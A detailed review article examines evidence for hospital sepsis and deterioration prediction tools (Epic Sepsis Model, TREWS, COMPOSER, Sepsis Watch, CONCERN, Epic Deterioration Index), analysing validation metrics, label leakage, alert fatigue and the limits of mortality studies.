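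Epic also argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher threshold would send fewer false alarms to ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of the sepsis cases. Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for its alerts, which is within Epic's suggested range. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on it.

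The definition of sepsis helps explain why Wong, Otles and colleagues found the model less accurate than Epic had claimed. Epic trained the model on patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Otles and colleagues used clinical criteria instead. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, but called its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model trained on that definition learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and the cases they never recognise are missing from its training.

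### Scores that rise after a doctor's order

The first version also counted antibiotics among its inputs, which can cause a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, which a nurse gives at once. At 10:15 the antibiotics push the model's score over the threshold, and at 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A validation that counts every alert before 11:00 credits the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor acted before the alert.

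In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from this kind of hindsight. They evaluated the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, using three progressively earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the clinician's first order for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids.

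| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the clinician's first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. About 5% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, and an alert before the first order did not help staff identify who would develop it. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so a warning would be most useful before that first order.

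Leakage probably accounts for only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. To test for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The comparison may also understate both models' performance, because it uses each patient's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so their scores usually had more time to peak. None of this makes the model useful as an early warning, but an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that it ranked patients backwards.

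Late alerts were also common in two county emergency departments in Texas. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits and found a median warning time of zero minutes. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 31% involved sepsis at some point. When the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%.

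### Why hospitals get different results

Published AUROCs for the first version of the model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that variation comes from the evaluation method, since Kamran and colleagues got 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 for the same model at the same hospital.

In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Fever, a fast heart rate and abnormal blood results distinguish septic patients from healthy people much better than from patients having chemotherapy.

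A hospital can report a high AUROC because many of its cases are easy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 encounters at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the patients had gone home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are much more like the patients a ward nurse monitors, the AUROC was 0.75.

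The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. On the same encounters, the AUROC was 0.94 with the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 with the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

### The second version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

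The older evidence therefore still applies to many hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled studies of several Epic tools, including the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts decline from any cause. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the review covered 22 studies and 34 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of these studies tested its first-generation models, and pointed to a newer validation at four health systems.

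*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted the model to their own patients before switching it on. To compare the systems, the investigators set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
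|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. On the same encounters, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. More importantly, the second version kept nearly all of its accuracy when the investigators counted only scores from before clinicians ordered a culture, lactate test or antibiotic. It typically flagged the cases it caught between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

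The 60% sensitivity somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. During the first hour, the model gives no reliable score to a patient without a blood count, so the investigators excluded anyone who became septic in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching 42% of all cases, although staff may well have recognised many of the excluded patients on arrival.

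Clinicians' suspicion can also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used in this study, a patient has sepsis only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so cases that staff never suspected are not counted. A false alert can also appear correct if it prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. Sepsis rates did not change at any site after the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring.

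Dutta and colleagues avoided this second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians acted. This holds for cultures and antibiotics, but the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The new model still uses medication and procedures as inputs, so it may still depend on doctors' suspicions, though perhaps less than the old one did.

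A warning a few hours before the formal onset of sepsis may not be early for an attentive doctor. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians answering a sepsis survey are presumably quicker to think of sepsis than doctors on a busy ward, so the gap in practice is probably smaller.

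### Whether the alerts changed treatment

Alerts from an inaccurate model can still help if they get antibiotics to some patients sooner, but even an accurate model can fail if nobody responds to its alerts. The studies of treatment have conflicting results.

Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports an emergency department study in which the model did not change the time to antibiotics overall. Patients who scored 6 or more received antibiotics after 136 minutes, compared with 186 for those who scored lower, but high scorers are also the patients who look sickest.

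A randomised trial at MetroHealth had a better result. Alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients received antibiotics a little under an hour sooner, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said pharmacists appreciated the system most because it brought them into the decision. Alerting a second person who can act may matter as much as the score.

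Evidence on deaths is much weaker. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved patients' outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues distrust this result because the investigators identified sepsis from billing codes. Suppose 15 of 100 sepsis patients die, and the alert then leads doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with milder sepsis, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 15% to 10%, although the number of deaths is the same.

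Many hospitals already had simpler alerts based on fixed rules. SIRS, the best known, counts abnormalities in temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. TechTarget also reported a comparison at five hospitals in which Epic's first version was more accurate than SIRS and two similar scores at higher thresholds, but gave later warnings and missed more cases. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* that the investigators had set the threshold several points higher than most customers do, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. A lower threshold would also give more false alerts. The comparison covered accuracy and timing, not whether patients fare better under Epic's model than under the rules it replaced.

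### What an override rate can show

The evidence that Epic's model causes alert fatigue is mostly indirect. Wong, Otles and colleagues inferred fatigue from the number of alerts, and their study couldn't measure responses because it excluded patients whose alerts staff could see. The 2026 validation also counted alerts without measuring responses. At the thresholds in the table above, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the number substantially, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

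Hospitals can measure alert fatigue directly by recording how often staff act on alerts and how often they override them (dismiss them without acting). But a high override rate does not by itself show that staff are ignoring warnings. In the Michigan figures, a perfect reviewer would dismiss all 6,128 false alerts, or 88% of the total. If she also dismissed the 660 alerts for patients who got timely antibiotics anyway, she would override 97% of alerts and no patient would be worse off.

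An exhausted reviewer who dismissed 88% of alerts at random would have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer who dismissed only the false ones, so a hospital that tracked only that rate could not tell them apart. The exhausted reviewer would dismiss about 740 of the 843 true alerts, including about 160 of the 183 that could have changed a patient's treatment.

Acting on more alerts isn't necessarily better, either. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead to needless antibiotics and draw staff away from patients with sepsis whom the model hasn't flagged. They cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of about 60% might balance alert fatigue against better decisions. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the second version's positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

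To judge its reviewers, a hospital would have to follow up the patients whose alerts they dismissed, and count a dismissal as a mistake if the patient turned out to have sepsis that nobody was treating. This can still miss some errors because, as Epic acknowledges, a low threshold also catches patients who are deteriorating for reasons other than sepsis. A nurse who dismisses such an alert is right that the patient doesn't have sepsis, but the patient still needs help.

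## TREWS and COMPOSER, sepsis alerts that a doctor or nurse evaluates

Two American sepsis systems keep a record of each reviewer's decision, which is needed to check whether reviewers dismiss the right alerts. With TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), from Johns Hopkins University, a doctor records whether the patient has sepsis. With COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, a nurse records what she will do about the alert. Studies of both systems found fewer deaths, but neither study randomised patients, so other explanations are possible.

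### A TREWS alert, from icon to treatment

TREWS computes a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and the patient's history. Its developers left antibiotics out of the inputs, so ordering them can't raise the score, as it could in the first version of Epic's sepsis alert. When the score crosses the threshold, an icon appears beside the patient's name in the clinician's list. There is no pop-up, and the doctor can keep working without responding. A nurse can also review the alert first and pass it to a doctor if the patient seems confused or shows signs of a new or worsening infection.

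Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart. It lists the measurements behind the alert, with stars beside the most important ones, and shows which sepsis treatments have begun. The doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until she knows more. If she confirms sepsis, she still has to order the antibiotics and fluids herself, which she can do from the same page.

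Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The version of TREWS there held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted something they could verify. The delay probably made the alerts easier to trust, but it also reduced the warning time.

### What doctors did with 31,591 alerts

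Henry, Adams and colleagues analysed two years of TREWS alerts at five hospitals in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (2021). TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

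The investigators later identified the patients with sepsis from their records. Some figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Alert, not confirmed | 2,645 | 18,302 | 20,947 |
| No alert | 1,772 | 436,056 | 437,828 |
| Total | 9,805 | 459,614 | 469,419 |

The alerts alone had a sensitivity of 82% and a positive predictive value of 25%. If hospitals had acted only on confirmed alerts, the sensitivity would have been 55% and the positive predictive value 51%. Review would have screened out about seven false alerts for each true one.

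The real loss was probably smaller, because doctors could treat sepsis without confirming the alert. They were also judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so some dismissals were correct at the time. But others look like mistakes. Among 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and later received a substantial course, doctors who answered within three hours dismissed 712 alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss alerts for younger patients, for patients without typical symptoms, and during evening and night shifts.

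Half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who didn't meet the investigators' definition of sepsis. The definition may have missed some cases, or doctors may have accepted some false alerts. Henry and colleagues couldn't measure how many patients received antibiotics they didn't need.

The study also provides more direct evidence of alert fatigue than the Epic studies. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. The analysis accounted for new admissions to the unit, but not for everything else that could keep staff busy.

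### The lower death rate after a quick confirmation

Adams and colleagues published the mortality results in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients and that the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% with confirmation in that time and 18% without it.

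Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it can't show whether TREWS itself saved lives. The group without a quick confirmation also included patients whose alerts doctors had dismissed. So the comparison is partly between patients whose sepsis doctors recognised and patients whose sepsis they missed, and recognising sepsis would matter with or without software.

The comparison also doesn't show that confirming an alert saves lives, because the patients whose alerts were confirmed may have already been different from the others. Suppose 100 patients have easily recognised sepsis and 10 of them die, while 100 others have a more confusing illness and 20 of them die. Doctors quickly confirm 80 alerts in the first group and 40 in the second. Even if confirmation has no effect on survival, 16 of the 120 confirmed patients die (13.3%), compared with 14 of the other 80 (17.5%), a difference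 of 4.2 percentage points.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how severely ill they were, but they could adjust only for differences in the hospital record. Two patients with the same blood pressure and laboratory results can look very different at the bedside, and a doctor may confirm one alert and dismiss the other for a reason nobody recorded. There may also be some bias in the opposite direction, if doctors were quickest to confirm sepsis in patients who looked close to death.

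Staff could differ too. A doctor who answers alerts promptly may also check on patients more often and notice sooner when a treatment isn't working. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raises the possibility that patients with unanswered alerts had overwhelmed care teams. Adams told Freethink that the researchers had tried to control for as many factors as possible. Henry and colleagues' analysis of antibiotic timing adjusted for shift, recent alerts and admissions, whether clinicians worked in the emergency department, and their experience with TREWS, but none of these measures attentiveness.

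That analysis found that doctors ordered antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner when someone confirmed the alert within three hours. This doesn't establish that the alert prevents deaths by speeding up treatment, because a doctor who concludes that her patient has sepsis will usually click "confirm" and order antibiotics as part of the same decision. She might have reached that conclusion just as quickly without the alert.

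The definition of sepsis could add a further bias because it depends partly on doctors' orders, as in the studies of Epic's model. Wrongly confirmed alerts could therefore add patients with milder illnesses to the sepsis count.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* nevertheless calls this study a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* is more cautious, noting that confounding remains possible because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses. I think earlier treatment probably had some benefit, but we can't tell from the study how much of the 3.3 points it accounts for. The developers also have a financial interest in the result, since Johns Hopkins and two of the investigators are entitled to revenue from the company that licenses TREWS.

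### COMPOSER puts a nurse first

COMPOSER scores an emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours and updates the score every hour. If the score is above the threshold, an alert listing the main factors behind it appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The hospital chose to alert nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart in time.

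*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes three answers a nurse can give to an alert. "No infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours. "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" and "Will notify MD immediately" each silence it for 12 hours, and the second of these also lets the nurse message the doctor from the alert. Nurses chose "Will notify MD immediately" for about 55% of alerts and left only 5.9% unanswered.

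The doctor then decides whether to treat. Either the nurse or the doctor can wrongly dismiss an alert, and the eight-hour silence makes the nurse's mistake more serious. The benefit is that doctors receive only about half of the alerts. The workload was also light, with about 235 alerts a month across two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse.

### How COMPOSER abstains

A model can give a confident score for a patient unlike any in its training data, or a falsely low score because important laboratory results are missing. COMPOSER tries to detect both situations with a method called conformal prediction, which Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*.

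COMPOSER first condenses a patient's data into a short list of numbers. It then measures how unusual these numbers are compared with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. With a cut-off of 5%, for example, a patient would fail to match a set if fewer than 5% of its examples were as unusual as her numbers. If she matches neither set, COMPOSER labels her "indeterminate" instead of giving her a risk score.

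In tests on 515,720 patients, COMPOSER abstained from about 20% of its hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. In the median test group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis got no prediction at all while they were developing it.

At one hospital's emergency department, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler neural network, but its positive predictive value was only slightly higher, at 13.4% compared with 13.0%. If both models caught the same number of cases, 78% fewer false alarms should have raised the positive predictive value to about 40%, so the two measures presumably count alarms differently. Fewer false alarms are still useful, but they don't mean that a nurse can trust each alert much more.

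When COMPOSER abstains, it also isn't obvious how staff should treat the indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one, as Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge. In San Diego, nurses saw no alert for either kind of patient, because only a score above the threshold triggered one. The developers suggest distinguishing the reasons for abstaining, so that staff could, for example, order laboratory tests when missing results were the reason.

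Conformal prediction doesn't resolve cases where a patient resembles those in the training data but is still hard to diagnose. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a successor to COMPOSER for these cases. When COMPOSER's score falls in a range where few alerts are correct, the new system uses a large language model to evaluate 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.

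### San Diego before and after the alerts

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER went live in December 2022 with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, which could easily be due to chance. The study's headline reduction of 1.9 points, or 17%, compares the 9.5% with a statistical forecast of 11.4% for the same months without COMPOSER.

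The forecast adjusted for season, patient numbers, age, severity of illness, other diseases and COVID-19 infection. Adjusting for season is sensible because the alerts ran mainly in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But more than half of the reported benefit comes from deaths that the model predicted but didn't happen. The lower bound of the model's confidence interval for expected mortality was 9.8%, so about four more deaths would have put the actual rate inside the interval.

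The model's winter data came from the pandemic. If COVID-19 had become less deadly by early 2023, infected patients would have been more likely to survive than similar patients in earlier winters. Adjusting for whether patients were infected wouldn't account for that change, so the model's mortality forecast would be too high even if COMPOSER had no effect.

The hospital had also spent six months preparing for the launch, with surveys and teaching sessions for nurses. Those sessions could have made staff quicker to suspect sepsis even without an alert. Boussina and colleagues report no other quality improvement projects at the time, but a before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from that of the training.

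Care improved somewhat. The share of patients who received all the recommended tests and treatments was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. The rate for timely antibiotics was 84.6%, compared with a forecast of 82.8%, and the rate for recommended fluids was 59.3%, compared with a forecast of 53.9%. Patients' organ function also worsened slightly less over the next three days.

These gains seem too small to account for the 22 deaths that COMPOSER supposedly prevented. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1,120 during the study. If a fifth were correct, as in earlier tests, they identified about 225 patients with sepsis. About 26 of those patients would have died at the forecast rate, so the alerts would have had to prevent more than four in five of these deaths. This estimate is crude, because the flagged patients may have been sicker than average and the alerts more accurate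 than before, but it's still hard to believe that the alerts alone prevented 22 deaths.

The number of patients with sepsis also rose from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 after it, while deaths stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. Winter could explain the increase in cases. But this study's definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors' orders, so the alerts could have added milder cases to the count and made the mortality rate look lower. The patients' typical severity scores were unchanged, which is some evidence against this.

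Mortality fell significantly at the hospital serving poorer patients but not at the specialist centre, although treatment improved at both. That difference could be due to chance because there were so few deaths at each hospital.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that nurses' messages to doctors explain the lower mortality, because patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses chose to notify a doctor. This association has the same weakness as confirmation in TREWS, because nurses' answers seem largely to reflect existing differences between patients. Patients whose nurses notified a doctor received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than patients whose alerts went unanswered, but so did patients whom staff were already treating. Even when nurses answered "no infection suspected", antibiotics came about 13 hours sooner, although that result just missed statistical significance.

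### What randomised trials have measured

A trial can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning patients or hospital units to care with or without alerts. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in how easy the patients' illnesses are to recognise and how attentive the staff are. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two such trials in emergency care.

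One is the MetroHealth trial of Epic's alert, which sped up antibiotics. Its 598 patients with sepsis also spent a median of 24.1 of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital with the alert, compared with 22.5 without it. The other, in Thailand, randomised clusters of patients and analysed 574 with sepsis. Alerts raised the share receiving antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The mortality effect that review reported for machine-learning alerts came from its two non-randomised sepsis studies.

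An earlier randomised trial, which Boussina and colleagues cite, found lower mortality with a machine-learning alert. It included only 142 patients, so the result could depend on a few deaths.

These trials support the claim that alerts can speed up treatment, but they were too small to test the mortality reductions reported for TREWS and COMPOSER. Detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5% with 80% power would take about 4,000 patients with sepsis in each group, and more if the investigators randomised whole departments.

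Even a clear effect on mortality wouldn't show that machine learning was responsible. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of sepsis alerts in general and found 19% lower mortality (confidence interval 9% to 29%), which is close to the relative reductions reported for TREWS and COMPOSER. Any alert may help by drawing attention to sepsis, or studies of different alerts may share the same biases.

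A trial to measure the effect of clinician review would give every group the same model. In some groups an alert would automatically start a set of tests, while in others a doctor or nurse would have to agree first. The studies of TREWS and COMPOSER did not make this comparison.

### Sepsis Watch at another health system

A hospital that buys an alert also needs to know whether it will work on its own patients. Duke University's Sepsis Watch updates its risk score every hour and checks every five minutes whether emergency patients meet the criteria for sepsis. During a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and another measure put seven at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

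*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. This is good evidence that the model can rank patients correctly by sepsis risk outside Duke, although easy emergency cases can raise the AUROC, as they did for Epic's second version.

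The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252 in the study. At that average, about three-quarters or more of the flags would be false, so Summa's staff would still have many to check.

Other hospitals have found it harder to use a model developed elsewhere. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to use TREWScore, an earlier system for predicting septic shock, in intensive care in the Netherlands. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* describes the problems they had with the patient population, the model's inputs and the definition of the outcome. A model may depend on a measurement that another hospital takes less often or records differently.

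A model that stays accurate at a new hospital will still have different users there. Sandhu (2020) interviewed Duke's emergency doctors and rapid response nurses about fitting Sepsis Watch into their routines. The Summa study measured only the model's accuracy on old records, so it can't show whether Summa's clinicians would respond to the alerts or treat patients sooner because of them.

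## CONCERN and the Epic Deterioration Index, from a displayed score to an automatic call for help

Sepsis alerts warn of one illness, while CONCERN and the Epic Deterioration Index warn that a patient is getting worse, whatever the cause. CONCERN shows a coloured icon on the patient list and relies on staff to notice it and act. But at 11 hospitals in New Jersey, a high enough Epic score automatically notifies the rapid response team, without waiting for anyone on the ward to ask for help.

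### How CONCERN detects a nurse's worry

Nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs, according to a review by Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and writes more down, perhaps taking an extra blood pressure reading at 3 a.m. and adding a comment. Her colleagues rarely read these entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that electronic records have no equivalent of the coloured sheet that nurses could once put at the front of a paper chart.

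CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) computes a risk level from these charting habits. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. The model uses the last 24 hours of a patient's record, including when and how often nurses made entries, to predict deterioration in the next 24. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, which all the patient's nurses and doctors can see. Double-clicking the icon shows the reasons for the level. CONCERN doesn't use pop-ups, which can add to alert fatigue, and doesn't require anyone to respond.

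CONCERN is designed to pick up nurses' suspicions from their charting, whereas Epic's first sepsis model picked up doctors' suspicions by accident, through their antibiotic orders. The nurse who did the charting may learn little from a red icon, but it can alert a doctor with many other patients or a nurse starting the next shift.

Clinicians therefore both supply CONCERN's information and review its output, so they and the system can make the same errors. If no nurse has worried about a patient, the icon may stay green even if he is very ill, which could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have looked more closely. If nurses respond to a red icon by charting more, the extra charting could also keep it red.

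### The trial in 74 hospital units

Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN in two health systems in the northeastern United States between October 2020 and October 2022. They randomly assigned 37 acute and intensive-care units to display the icon and 37 to continue without it. Hospital policies on when to call for help were the same in both groups. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the original plan for a three-phase time series, but the team switched to randomising units before the trial began.

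The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| First event in the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
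| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |

The hazard is the rate at which patients die at a given moment, among those still in hospital and still being followed. If 10 in 10,000 such patients died on a particular day in the usual-care units, a hazard ratio of 0.644 means that about 6.4 in 10,000 would die that day in the CONCERN units, which is the reported 35.6% reduction. Investigators use hazards because some patients stay much longer than others and so have more time to die. In this trial, hazards also let investigators count a patient who moved between CONCERN and usual-care units in one group before the move and in the other after it.

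The absolute difference was four deaths per 1,000 stays, and NEJM Clinician gives the number needed to treat as 250. Stays averaged 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 days without it. Rossetti and colleagues report this as an 11.2% reduction, although their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%.

The fall in sepsis is less convincing than the fall in deaths. The hazard of sepsis was 18% lower with CONCERN before adjusting for differences between the patients, but only 7.5% lower afterward. The trial also used the Sepsis-3 definition, which depends partly on doctors' orders, so the icon could have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis.

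### Could a coloured icon prevent a third of deaths?

An icon can save a life only if staff act differently because of it. The clearest sign that they did is the 25% increase in the hazard of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Rossetti and colleagues interpret the increase as earlier rescue, citing evidence that delayed transfers increase deaths. That is plausible, and a doctor with 15 patients and five minutes could well visit the one marked red first.

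The size of the effect is harder to believe, partly because of how the trial counted deaths. In each group, the four kinds of event in the table and the patients discharged alive add up exactly to the total number of stays. Each stay therefore has only one outcome, the first to occur, and a patient who developed sepsis and later died counts only as a sepsis case. The death rates of 0.55% and 0.95% exclude patients who died after one of the other events. If 10% of the 3,039 sepsis patients later died, roughly the rate in San Diego's COMPOSER study, the table includes 446 deaths and leaves out about 300.

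This matters because transfers rose. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers in the CONCERN group than expected. In the worst case, clinicians responding to the icon moved 100 dying patients to intensive care, where they died, and the trial recorded a reduction in deaths when none had occurred. Intensive care surely saved some of the extra patients transferred, but the 2024 preprint doesn't give the count of all deaths in each group that would settle the question.

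The exclusions could also have favoured CONCERN. Rossetti and colleagues left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the events. If a red icon prompted a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, the analysis could exclude that patient but count the death of a similar patient in a usual-care unit.

Differences between units could also have affected the results. The usual-care group had 12 intensive-care units and the CONCERN group had nine. The analysis of deaths adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but the main analysis of length of stay did not. Neither adjusted for COVID-19, although the trial ran during the pandemic and hospitals often grouped infected patients in particular units. With only 74 units in the trial, chance could have put more of those COVID-19 units in one group. The published confidence interval for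 deaths is almost exactly as wide as it would be if every death were independent, so it barely accounts for such differences.

The shorter stays also suggest that rescue doesn't explain all of the results. Patients went home about 15 hours sooner on average, though most never had any of the four events. A green icon may have made doctors more confident about discharging patients, but a difference between the units could also explain the shorter stays.

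CONCERN has stronger evidence than most deterioration alerts because its trial randomly assigned which units had it. It probably did some good, but the trial can't establish a reduction as large as a third. The trial also can't show how well clinicians reviewed the icon. Unlike TREWS, which records whether a doctor confirmed or dismissed each alert, CONCERN doesn't collect a response, so nobody can count the red icons that staff saw and wrongly ignored.

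### A score of 60 notifies the response team

The Epic Deterioration Index is part of Epic's record software. The Hospitalist describes it as a regression model that predicts whether a patient will need a rapid response team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and updates its score every 15 minutes.

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, began validating the index at its main hospital in February 2023. The Becker's Hospital Review article *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the first alerts were too sensitive. After adjusting them, the team settled on green for scores up to 30, yellow for 31 to 59 and red for 60 or more. It also decided to send the alerts to the rapid response team rather than to the patient's doctor or bedside nurse.

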